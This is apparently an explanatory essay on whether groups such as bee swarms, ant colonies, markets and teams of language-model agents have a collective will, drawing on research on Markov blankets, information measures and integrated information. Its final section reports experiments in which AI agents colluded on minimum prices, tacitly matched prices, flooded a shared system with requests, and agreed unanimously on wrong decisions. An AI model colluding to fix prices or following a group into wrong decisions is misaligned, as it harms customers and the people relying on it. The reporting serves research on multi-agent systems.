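A swarm differs from McClelland's pair because its collective result changes what its members aim for. A scout that has been dancing for the pink box ends up flying to the yellow one with the others. The scouts were competing over the choice of site itself, and because the two boxes were identical, their shared aim of a good home gave them no reason to prefer either one. This answers the objection that every scout wanted a good home all along and the swarm settled only the means. The swarm seems to have a steering will on this one matter, with no separate part to exercise it.

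### Ants, and people who may not talk

Ant colonies show that a preference can belong to the group. In *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, Gal and Kronauer (2022) warmed the ground under nests until the colonies evacuated them. Larger colonies left at higher temperatures, so the temperature at which a colony leaves isn't a fixed property of its ants. In Gal and Kronauer's model, it comes from a balance between ants that excite their neighbours and an inhibiting influence that acts across the whole colony.

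Colonies can also be more consistent than their members. According to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, earlier experiments found that too many options, or a decoy, could mislead single ants but not colonies. A decoy is an inferior third option that changes how a chooser ranks the other two.

*How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple rule that reproduces how ant colonies choose nests. Each ant accepts a nest and recruits others to it, or rejects it and keeps looking. Suppose ten ants have standards from 1 to 10, and each accepts any nest whose quality exceeds her standard. A nest of quality 5.5 satisfies five ants, and one of quality 7.5 satisfies seven. A third nest of quality 3.5 satisfies three, but it doesn't change the other two counts, so the colony still favours the best nest.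 Similarly, in the simulations in *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units*, a third option changed the choices of some individual units but not the choice of the group.

This looks like the independence condition that causes problems in Arrow's theorem. The ants in the example avoid those problems because they disagree only about how good a nest must be for them to accept it. They would all rank the nests in the same order, so majority preferences can't form a cycle.

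Groups have disadvantages too. The acorn ant study also cites an experiment in which colonies did better than single ants at a difficult perceptual task but worse at an easy one. Recruited ants go on to recruit others, so a colony can commit to an early mistake that a single ant would have noticed.

Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, gave ants and people the same puzzle at different sizes. Both had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits, which required some moves that looked wrong at first. The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) explains that the ants mistook the load for food and tried to carry it home. The ants worked alone or in groups of about seven or about 80, and the people worked alone or in groups of six to nine or 26. Some human groups could not speak or gesture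 and wore surgical masks and sunglasses, so they had to communicate mostly by pulling, as ants do.

Giancotti reports in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* that very few single ants ever solved the puzzle. Small groups of ants solved it about half the time, and large groups always did if they had enough tries. About 60 per cent of people working alone solved it in under 13 attempts, compared with 17 per cent of human groups that couldn't talk and 75 per cent of those that could. People did better than ants on average, although the best ant groups beat the worst human groups.

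The large ant groups did well because they kept going in one direction. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then starts to pull whichever way the load is already moving. With 80 ants, no newcomer can change the direction much, so the load's motion works as a short-term memory that no single ant has. This keeps the load sliding along a wall until it reaches an opening.

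Human groups without speech also followed the first movement, with worse results. Force meters on their handles showed that the first people to pull effectively took a majority vote, and everyone else quickly complied. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* says that people preferred joining the consensus to acting on their own considered opinions, so the group tried the most obvious moves first. Talking removed this handicap but helped little beyond that. According to the same page, groups that talked performed about as well as their average member, which suggests that they weren't good at working out whom to follow.

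These results are strong evidence of collective intelligence but weaker evidence of a collective will, because every ant already wanted to take the load to the nest. The group added a memory and a better way of getting there. Individual ants also did some of the steering. Ofer Feinerman, who led the team, says in CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that a group relying only on its collective motion would get stuck in dead ends, and that individual ants who know the way help to free it.

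### One person as a series of rivals

Turchin put a person's will at the top of a hierarchy of control. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), denied that this top position exists. He thought a person's will arises from bargaining between their present and future selves. If he was right, even the most familiar kind of will has no controller.

Ainslie started from experiments on how people and animals value delayed rewards. In a simple form of his rule, a reward of size A after a delay D has a present value of

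V = A / (1 + D)

Suppose someone can have 50 now or 100 after 1.5 units of time. The smaller reward is worth 50 to her and the larger 100/2.5, or 40, so she takes the smaller. If both rewards are 5 units further away, the smaller is worth 50/6, or 8.3, and the larger 100/7.5, or 13.3. She therefore plans to wait for the larger reward, then changes her mind when the smaller one is less than half a unit away. Her earlier and later selves want different things, even though she has learned nothing new.

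Now suppose she faces four such choices, 5 units apart, and expects to make them all the same way:

| Choice | Value of smaller reward | Value of larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 5 units later | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 10 units later | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 15 units later | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Total | 66.0 | 67.0 |

The larger rewards have a slightly higher total value. With only the first three choices, the smaller ones would still have the higher total, 62.9 to 61.3. In Ainslie's account, a rule such as "I don't drink on weekdays" works by making each choice a precedent for the rest. A drink on Tuesday then not only spoils a clear head on Wednesday but also makes the drinker less confident of not drinking on Thursday.

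Whether she gains by waiting today depends largely on how strong a precedent each choice sets. Waiting leaves her 10 worse off today, and the later larger rewards together are worth about 11 more to her now than the smaller ones. She therefore gains only if waiting today makes her later selves at least 90 percentage points more likely to wait too. With ten choices in view instead of four, about 51 points would be enough. This helps to explain why people make rules for things they expect to face repeatedly. It also helps to explain why "just this once" is such an effective excuse, since giving in today is no evidence about tomorrow if today really is an exception.

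Michael Bratman questioned whether this reasoning is sound. Today's choice may be good evidence of what someone will do tomorrow without causing it, and a person who holds out only to get good news about herself seems confused. Ainslie's defenders can answer that this evidence affects later choices, because a smoker who has just given in expects to fail again, and that expectation weakens her reason to hold out next time.

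Unlike the members of a group, a person's successive selves share a body and most of their memories, and a later self can't punish an earlier one. But the bargain between them settles which goal the person's action serves, which is what a will is supposed to do and what McClelland's pair never manages. The self who is choosing now would take the 50 if this were the only choice, but takes the 100 because of the later choices. Ainslie's account is still contested, and people who attribute self-control to a separate faculty won't accept it as evidence about groups.

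### The market, and an answer for Turchin

A market is the hardest case, because it adjusts at least as well as a swarm does. Suppose that at a price of p, buyers want 100 − p tonnes of wheat and sellers offer 3p tonnes. These amounts match at a price of 25, when 75 tonnes are sold. A bad harvest then cuts what sellers offer by 20 tonnes at every price. At the old price there would be a shortage of 20 tonnes, but the price rises to 30, where buyers want 70 tonnes and sellers offer the same amount.

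The market price settles at a new level instead of returning to the old one, just as Joslyn's ball comes to rest in a new place when the valley changes shape. But the market does bring the gap between the amounts people want and offer back to zero. That looks more like active control, especially as sellers could have responded to the shortage by keeping the price at 25 and letting people queue.

*On Kent McClelland's paper about social power* (Powers, 1993) gives a reason to doubt that this is control. When someone opens a bagel shop, anyone who pays the price gets a bagel, but the arrangement doesn't make anybody want one. Powers called such if-then arrangements contingencies, and thought they form an impersonal social system but "are not control actions in themselves". McClelland agreed, and added that the people who run businesses and governments set up contingencies to control their own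 perceptions of order and material well-being. On this account, a market is not itself a controller, although it contains many controllers.

Turchin could reply that control doesn't have to be in a separate part. He never said this about swarms, but his definitions allow it. For him an agent is an organised set of actions, and the same actions can be spread over many bodies. Control also needs a representation, but his dialogue *Epistemology* requires only some procedure that produces the representation from a state of the world. In a swarm, the number of scouts at a site represents how much support it has. Scouts act on that number when they start piping, and they then silence the remaining dancers. The scouts thus carry out a set of actions that restricts them, based on a representation of them. Beer's System Five and Levin's tissue are spread out in a similar way. Several managers can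 perform System Five between them, and the tissue rebuilds a leg that no single cell could represent. Heylighen would find the reply harder to accept, because he described control as something a separate system exerts.

The reply defends the cybernetic view against the example of the swarm, but by its looser standard a market could also be a metasystem, since a price reflects how scarce something is and limits what people can afford. Turchin might not have objected, since he thought markets help to guide industry in a democracy.

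A market could be a metasystem and still have no will. When the price of wheat rises to 30, a baker buys less of it, but she and the farmer are each still trying to make their own living. The price changes what they do without giving them a goal to serve, whereas a swarm's decision sends every bee to the same tree. If the farmers formed a cartel and agreed to hold the price at 40, each would have to hold back grain he would rather sell. The cartel would then have a goal that overrides what its members would do separately, and could pursue it without a chairman if the farmers punished anyone who broke the agreement.

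## How the boundary could be measured, and whether experience matters

The farmers who hold back grain belong to the farmers' cartel, but the lorry drivers who report cheats and the owner of the warehouse that stores the surplus may belong to it too. Several researchers have proposed finding the boundary of such a group statistically, by recording what everyone does and working out whose behaviour depends on whose. A different measurement is supposed to show whether the group feels anything.

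### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes what lies inside a system statistically independent of what lies outside it:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

The vertical bar means "given". Once we know the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside doesn't help us predict the inside, or the other way round.

Suppose demand for a factory's chairs is equally likely to be high or low. Customers place large orders 90 per cent of the time when demand is high and 20 per cent of the time when it is low. The factory's planners see only the orders. They add a night shift 80 per cent of the time when orders are large and 10 per cent of the time when orders are small.

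| What we know | Chance of a night shift |
|---|---|
| Demand is high | 73% |
| Demand is low | 24% |
| Orders are large and demand is high | 80% |
| Orders are large and demand is low | 80% |

Demand helps us predict the night shift only if we don't know the orders, so the orders are a blanket between the two. If one planner's sister works for a big customer and tells her about demand over the phone, the blanket also has to include those calls.

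*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule for a network of causes and effects. The blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. The last group is included because two causes of one effect can be informative about each other. For example, if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained.

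The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a much larger role in *Life as we know it* (2013), arguing that the inside of any system with a blanket will appear to model its surroundings and act on them to preserve itself. The factory illustrates part of this idea. When a night shift is running, there is a 75 per cent chance that demand is high, so the planners' actions carry information about demand, which they never see.

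In Friston's theory, such systems keep down a quantity called free energy:

F = −ln p(s) + D

Here s is what reaches the system through its blanket, and −ln p(s) is its "surprise", which rises as s becomes less probable. D measures how far the system's implicit guess about the outside is from the best guess it could make given s. Large orders have a probability of 0.55, so their surprise is 0.60. When they arrive, the best guess gives high demand a probability of 0.82. If the planners act as though the chances were even, D is 0.26 and F is 0.86. Improving their guess can lower F to 0.60, which corresponds to perception. They can lower F further only by changing which orders they receive, which corresponds to action.

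This covers many things. Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues discuss two pendulum clocks that hang from one beam. The beam is a Markov blanket between the clocks, and its movements bring them into step, so each clock's swing carries information about the other's. Formally, each clock infers the other's motion, much as Turchin's hydrogen molecule formally controls itself.

Kirchhoff and colleagues call this "mere active inference" and deny that it makes the clocks autonomous. An autonomous system also needs a model of how its actions affect its future, so that it can choose between them. An animal that can't swim, for example, keeps away from a river bank because of what would happen if it fell in. This requirement is sensible, but it accounts for most of the distinction between agents and clocks, and someone could adopt it without mentioning blankets.

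### Blankets inside blankets

Kirchhoff and colleagues also hold that blankets nest. A cell has one, and so do the organ it belongs to, the whole organism, and sometimes the organism together with part of its environment. The factory's planning office could have a blanket of memos and phone calls inside the factory's larger blanket of orders and deliveries. The office and the factory can both be systems at once.

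They add that a collection of blanketed systems forms a larger one only if its collective behaviour feeds back on the members and helps to sustain the whole. A bee swarm seems to meet this condition, since the number of scouts at a site changes what each scout does next and keeps the swarm together when it leaves. A crowd on a railway platform also affects its members, but nothing it does helps to sustain it. The condition resembles Turchin's idea of control but doesn't require a separate controller.

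### Fitting one agent to a group

In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) used simulations to compare a group with its members. Their agents used active inference, meaning they chose actions that they expected to keep free energy low. The agents chose repeatedly between three slot machines. One machine had an 80 per cent chance of giving the outcome the agents usually preferred, and the other two each had a 20 per cent chance. The agents already knew these odds.

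Each group had 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal members who never touched the machines. One extra agent passed them the results, they voted on what to play next, and another extra agent played it. The researchers treated the results and plays as the group's blanket and fitted a model of a single player to them. They compared the group's decisiveness, meaning how reliably a player chooses the option it thinks best, with that of its members.

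| Set-up | Decisiveness of the group |
|---|---|
| Identical members, with each machine's chance of being played equal to its share of the votes | The same as the members' |
| The same voting rule, but members differ in decisiveness | Similar to their average, though it rises more slowly |
| The machine with the most votes always wins | Much higher, especially in large groups |
| Members want different outcomes | Much lower |

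The third result also appears in a simpler case with two machines. Suppose each member votes for the better machine 60 per cent of the time. If the group plays each machine in proportion to its votes, it also chooses the better one 60 per cent of the time. If the majority always wins and a coin toss settles ties, a group of four chooses the better machine 65 per cent of the time and a group of a hundred about 98 per cent. The group can therefore be far more decisive than any of its members just because of how it counts votes.

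The fourth result is a problem for anyone looking for a collective will, because a group of decisive members who want different things can look from outside like one careless player. Waade and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between models that produce the same behaviour. They also placed the agents inside a blanket by hand and chose a model that suited the task. Their simulations show how to describe a group whose boundary is already known, but not how to find that boundary.

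Exact matches between the two levels may be rare. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) proves that agents of a particular design together carry out a form of Bayesian inference, but calls the result "very fragile" because simple changes to the agents or their interactions destroy it. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) builds a model of a whole school of fish that estimates the direction in which the water gets darker, and hypothesizes that the school carries out this inference through its collective movement.

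### The map and the territory

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) objected in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that researchers had mistaken a feature of their models for a feature of the world. Markov blankets began as a tool for working out which variables a calculation can ignore. The paper calls blankets used this way "Pearl blankets", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and uses "Friston blankets" for supposed physical boundaries between agents and their surroundings.

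A biologist who uses a Markov blanket to study a cell is doing inference with a model. If the cell itself infers what is happening beyond its blanket, that is inference within a model. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that only inference within a model could settle where an agent ends, and that it needs philosophical premises that the mathematics can't supply, however successful it is.

The factory example supports them. The orders are a blanket only because we started with the night shift as the inside. If we start with the orders instead, their blanket is demand and the night shift. That choice is just as correct, but nobody would conclude that a pile of orders is an agent. Friston made similar choices when he simulated a "primordial soup" of drifting particles. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and traced their blanket through electrochemical influences alone,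 although the particles also exerted mechanical forces on one another.

The paper drew 35 published commentaries. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agreed that drawing conclusions about the world from a merely useful description is dangerous, but thought there was a continuum between the two readings. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, defended a realist reading, on which a good model can capture real structure. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) pointed out that anyone who wants to learn from their own actions needs a representation of where they end, so it placed the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argued that the objection should go further, because even real Friston blankets wouldn't do what their supporters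 want. In *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues answered the commentaries and criticised the "indiscriminate use" of blankets and the free energy principle.

The objection seems right about what a blanket proves, but blankets are not arbitrary. Once we have chosen the variables, the data can show that influence bypasses a proposed blanket, as it does through the planner's phone calls. A blanket is useful evidence of where influence passes between a group and its surroundings, but not of who sets the group's goals.

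### Individuality as a matter of degree

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, define an individual as something that carries information from its own past into its future. They wanted a method that visitors to another planet could use without knowing whether life there had cells or genes. They also wanted it to work for ant colonies and cultures, and to allow individuals to contain other individuals.

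Let S be the system, E its environment and n the time. I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Krakauer and colleagues use three quantities:

A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)

A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

A* measures how well the system's present state predicts its next one. They call this organismal individuality. A, or colonial individuality, measures how much the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment. Finally, nC measures how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system. Three simple devices, each with two states, show how these can differ:

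| | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock that always matches day and night, checked every 12 hours | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A lamp that someone switches over if a coin lands tails | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A weathervane that points wherever a random wind last blew | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We can predict the clock's next state from its present state or from the sky. To predict the lamp's next state, we need to know both its present state and the coin. The weathervane's present direction doesn't help us predict its next one. The clock has the highest possible organismal score for a device with two states, so a high score doesn't require life, let alone a will.

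To find a boundary, Krakauer and colleagues move variables from the environment into the system and check whether individuality increases. If two switches start in random positions and each keeps copying the other's last position, a system containing only the left switch has an A* of 0 and an nC of 1. Adding the right switch raises A* to 2 and lowers nC to 0, which is a good reason to treat the pair as one system. But if each switch keeps its own position, adding the right one still raises A*, from 1 to 2, even though neither switch affects the other.

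Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that A* and A never fall as a system grows, and that finding a precise boundary would require a penalty for size. Checking nC as well helps, because it was already 0 in the unconnected pair and adding the right switch doesn't lower it. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies a stricter test to groups of species. A group counts as an individual only if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if any addition makes the prediction worse. The search can be enormous, though. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is more than a million for 20 variables.

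The numbers are also hard to interpret. In an earlier paper with the same title, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer and colleagues expected A* − A to be high in communities. By 2020 they used A for colonies and A* for organisms, so a high A* − A now suggested an organism. Ikegami, in *Collective Intelligence in LLM Agents*, takes a value near zero as the mark of collective agency, because he thinks prediction then depends on relations between parts. He reports such values in interacting single-celled *Tetrahymena* and in the modules of the robot Alter3 when a person is talking to it. But the weathervane and a switch that keeps its own position also score zero, so a value near zero can't identify collective agency by itself.

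Even a perfect measure of persistence would miss much of what matters for a will. A monastery that has kept the same timetable for six centuries is much easier to predict from its own past than a new company that changes its plans every month, but the company may be steering more actively.

### Boundaries by closure

In *Levels of Control and Closure in Complex Semiotic Systems*, Joslyn looked instead at the direction of influence. He distinguished influences that cross a boundary in one direction from those that run both ways at once, which he called circular. The parts connected by circular influences form what he called a closure. If circular influences between a system and part of its environment become strong enough, the two become the inside of a new system, and whatever takes part in one-way influences forms its boundary.

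Suppose a newspaper reports on a town council that never reads it. The influence runs only from the council to the newspaper, so the newspaper remains an observer. If the council starts planning its announcements around the newspaper's deadlines, and the newspaper hires staff to suit the council's calendar, each increasingly shapes the other. According to Joslyn, the parts of the newspaper and council that deal with each other could become a new system, while the sports desk and the drains department stay outside it.

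Closure also comes in degrees. A totally closed system would exchange nothing with its surroundings and run down to equilibrium, while a totally open one would have no inside and so no identity. Organisms and other complex systems lie between these extremes. Joslyn also allowed that something can be part of several wholes at once, as a press officer might belong to both the council and the new system.

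Joslyn regarded a simple control system as a closure in which measurement, interpretation, decision and action form a loop with the environment. A system that measures but doesn't act, such as a weather station, is only a model. Likewise, a committee that receives reports but can't change anything isn't steering. But closure isn't enough for a collective will. McClelland's two controllers push the same variable towards different targets and strongly influence each other. They may form one system in Joslyn's sense even though their wills conflict.

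### Integrated information and exclusion

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, holds that a system has conscious experience to the degree that its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. To measure this, we find the cut through the system that makes the least difference and calculate how much cause and effect it would destroy, an amount called Φ (phi).

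The switches illustrate an early, simplified version of the measure. Each pair's present state gives 2 bits of information about its next state. When the switches copy each other, neither gives any information about its own next position, so both bits depend on the connection between them. When each switch keeps its own position, it gives 1 bit about its own next position, and the connection contributes nothing. A* is 2 for both pairs, but only the copying pair is integrated. Later versions of the theory use a more complicated measure, which nobody can calculate exactly for anything as large as a brain.

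The theory also includes an exclusion rule, which says that among overlapping systems that could be conscious, only the one with the most integrated information is. Tononi's reason was that an experience has definite borders. Without the rule, a person's brain might contain countless slightly different minds, each leaving out a few cells. The rule also prevents several overlapping systems from counting as causes of the same effect, which is also a concern in Kim's argument about mental causes.

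Suppose two people each have a Φ of 100, in made-up units, and while they talk the pair has a Φ of 3. Each person is conscious, but the pair isn't. Then suppose surgeons connect their brains with more and more artificial nerve fibres. If the pair's Φ rises to 101 while each person's stays at 100, a single new mind replaces the two. Tononi and Christof Koch described such a merger in 2015, and also concluded that neither two people in conversation nor the United States is conscious as a whole.

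On this theory, a group can become conscious only if its members stop being conscious, at least when the conscious part of the group includes the conscious parts of its members. A large company cannot become conscious while its staff communicate by email and meetings, because the connections within each person's brain are far denser than those between people. With nested Markov blankets, by contrast, a factory and its planners can all be systems at once.

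The exclusion rule is the most contested part of the argument, and the theory behind it is also contested. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that some very simple networks of logic gates would have more integrated information than a human brain. Tononi accepted that a large enough grid of such gates would be conscious. In 2025, the Cogitate collaboration published a large test of the theory and its main rival, and the results challenged predictions of both. Ruling out group consciousness based on this theory alone would be unwise.

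### Is the United States conscious?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued for a very different conclusion in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialists hold that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. Most also think that rabbits are conscious, and that an alien could be too, even without anything like a human brain.

Schwitzgebel then imagined an alien species whose brain is spread across limbs that can detach and keep thinking together by exchanging light signals. Another imagined species looks like a woolly mammoth but has millions of insects in its head instead of nerve cells. Both behave intelligently and talk about their experiences. He thought it would be prejudice to deny that they are conscious because their parts are separate or because some of those parts are animals.

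The United States also has parts that exchange huge amounts of information. It watches its borders, responds to attacks, trades with other countries, keeps records of itself and announces its plans. Schwitzgebel challenged materialists to name something a rabbit has and the United States lacks that plausibly matters for consciousness. He thought that every serious theory of consciousness has some bizarre consequence, and that materialists may have to accept that the United States is conscious.

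Exclusion would avoid the conclusion, but Schwitzgebel objected to rules of this kind. They make a person's consciousness depend on the larger system around them, even when nothing inside the person changes. In the example of the connected brains, a tiny increase in the pair's Φ could end both people's experience while they went on talking as before. It would be strange if something as important as consciousness made so little difference to behavior.

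A materialist has other replies. The insects in the mammoth's head are supposed to do everything that nerve cells do for an animal, but there is little reason to think that citizens do the same for a country. Many scientists also hold that consciousness requires information to become quickly available to the whole system, whereas news in a country reaches people at different times and in different versions. Schwitzgebel's argument shows that having people as parts isn't enough reason to deny that a group is conscious. It is less convincing as evidence that a country is conscious, because it depends on how closely a country's organisation resembles a mind's, and nobody knows which similarities matter.

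### Goals without feelings

List, whose conditions for agency don't mention experience, took the opposite view in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018). He argued tentatively that group agents have no experiences, partly because their members are much less integrated than the parts of a brain. On this view, a company can want to enter a new market and reason about how to do it without feeling disappointed if it fails. In the terms used earlier, it can have a steering will, or even a reasoned will, but no felt will.

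If this is possible, a collective will and moral status are separate matters. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, and the most widely accepted basis for moral status is the ability to feel pain or pleasure. A newborn baby can feel pain but has no policies or long-term plans, so it has moral status without a reasoned will. If List is right, a company can have a reasoned will without moral status. A court dissolving such a company should then consider the effects on staff, creditors and customers, but it doesn't have to consider the company for its own sake.

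Some philosophers think having goals is enough for moral status, since anything with goals can be better or worse off by its own standards. Companies would then have some moral status even if they feel nothing. But a chess program would also seem to have an interest in winning, so defenders of this view need to explain why some goals count and others don't.

List's conditions for holding a company responsible concern its judgement, information and control, and none of them requires feelings. A fine can therefore be justified and can change what a company does, even if only its owners and staff can suffer from it.

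The difference between will and experience matters a great deal for Turchin and Joslyn's super-beings, made of people with connected nervous systems. If the exclusion rule is right and a super-being became conscious, the members' own experience would end when they joined, even if their knowledge and habits survived. If conscious beings can contain other conscious beings, the members might lose nothing. The super-being could pursue the same goals in either case, so studying its will wouldn't show prospective members whether joining would end their own experience.

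## Experiments on groups of AI agents

Researchers can rerun a group of AI agents to find out why it acted as it did, which is impossible with a country. They can start the same group hundreds of times, change one instruction and read everything the agents write. The agents in these experiments are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The agents in a group are usually copies of one model, but each has its own instructions and its own view of what has happened.

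The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund research on when groups of AI agents form a "collective agent", with goals that nobody could predict from the members separately. Experimenters have already found many groups that behave differently from their members. It is harder to tell whether any of these groups has a goal, and copies of one model may agree just because they are alike.

### A convention nobody chose

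Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each pick one of ten letters. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent can see its own last five games and is instructed to collect as many points as it can. The instructions don't mention that there is a group.

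With all four models tested, the whole group ended up using one letter. With three of the models this took no more than about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 agents also settled on one letter. The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won much more often than others. With two of the models, some letters were favored in this way even though new agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters.

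To find out where the preference came from, the researchers cut the choice to two letters, Q and M. These are the results for Llama 3.1:

| Games the agent has already played | Chance that it picks M |
|---|---|
| None | 50.8% |
| One | 48.7% |
| Two | 56.3% |

The first two figures are consistent with the agents having no preference, but the third isn't, because the agents respond unevenly to mixed histories. An agent that played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, picks M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it picks Q only 45 per cent of the time. M therefore wins more games, which makes other agents more likely to use it.

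So the group has a bias that a new agent lacks. But the bias comes from how a single agent reacts to a particular history, and a researcher could discover it by showing that history to one agent on its own. The group produces such histories and amplifies the reaction. That is a good reason to test models in groups as well as alone, as Flint Ashery and colleagues recommend, but the emergence is fairly modest.

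The experiments also included agents that always used the losing letter. With enough of these committed agents, everyone else switched to it. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent in one model (a single agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent in another. It was larger when the group had settled on the letter it tended to favour. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that all started with the less favoured letter switched to the favoured one without any committed agents.

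Although that can look like a group returning to what it wants, the agents never had a stake in either letter. An agent that fails with one letter nearly always tries the other next time, since its only goal is to score points. The agents in the naming game settle how to pursue a goal they all had from the start, whereas many scouts in a bee swarm have to give up the site they were promoting.

Critics have called such results "observationally equivalent to data leakage", meaning that the models might be reproducing material about similar games from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by Flint Ashery and colleagues, points to further preliminary results on how groups of models differ from single ones. Leakage could explain why the agents converge at all, but it is harder to explain their preference for M over Q this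 way, because no textbook account of the game would recommend it.

### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

In De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), half of a group of agents starts with one meaningless option, such as the letter k, and half with another, such as z. One agent at a time sees a list of what all the others support and replies with the option it wants to support. The agents have no points to collect, don't remember earlier turns, and aren't instructed to agree with anyone. *Science Advances* published the final version in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

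Let m be the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z. For nine of the ten models tested, the chance that an agent picks k was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support k, so m is 0.2. If β is 3, the next agent picks k with probability 0.77, which is more than the 60 per cent who already support k, so the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is 0.55 and the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line between growing and shrinking is at β = 1.

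Complete agreement requires a stronger pull toward the majority (a higher β), because in a large group somebody nearly always dissents. When all the others agree, an agent dissents with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at a time. This number is below one only if β exceeds (ln N)/2. With a β of 3, a group of 50 averages about 0.1 dissenters and a group of 1,000 about 2.5. In most of the models, β also falls as the group grows, which makes complete agreement even harder.

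In groups of 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well short of its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. More capable models generally coordinated in larger groups, though all of these models are now old.

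The agents respond to each other, so their similarity alone can't explain this agreement. The groups started evenly split, and the researchers kept swapping the names of the options at random, so a built-in preference for one letter couldn't decide the result. Copies that ignored one another would have stayed close to an even split.

But the formula also describes a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. A magnet doesn't point in a direction to achieve a goal, and similarly, a group that has agreed on k doesn't use k for anything. De Marzo told Öz (2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*) that the experiment shows "a basic ingredient is in place" but doesn't show agents working together on complex tasks.

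Agreement matters more when the members would have chosen differently alone. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* mentions a follow-up in which groups of individually well-behaved AI agents agreed unanimously on wrong decisions. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which trios of models gave more utilitarian moral judgements than single models did. Such a group can do what its members would separately reject. To count as having a will, it would also have to keep to its judgement and act on it.

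### Copies that agree without consulting each other

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with newer models, all versions of the company's Claude. In one, 30 agents came online together to build a computer game, and 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". The agents hadn't agreed on these names, but they were the same model in the same situation.

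Agents that are alike can also behave in ways that look organised, and can cause failures that affect all of them at once. Agents managing jobs on a shared computer system all decided to request a turn many times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

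The agents with the private channel made an explicit agreement, like the wheat farmers' cartel. The others may have kept prices up only because each saw that a price war would hurt it, and copies of one model are likely to see this at the same time. Even the explicit agreement served each seller's own profit. A better sign of a collective goal would be the group stopping a seller that wanted to undercut the rest.

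### Measuring whether a group is a whole

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether a group of agents is just a collection or an integrated whole. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many others there are. Suppose the target is 500 and every agent guesses 40. The total is 400, which is too low, so they all go up to 60, and the total becomes 600, which is too high. Agents that all react alike can swing back and forth indefinitely, so some have to hold steady while others adjust.

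Riedl's measure depends on a distinction between kinds of information, which Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain at length. The information that two sources give about something, Y, has four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

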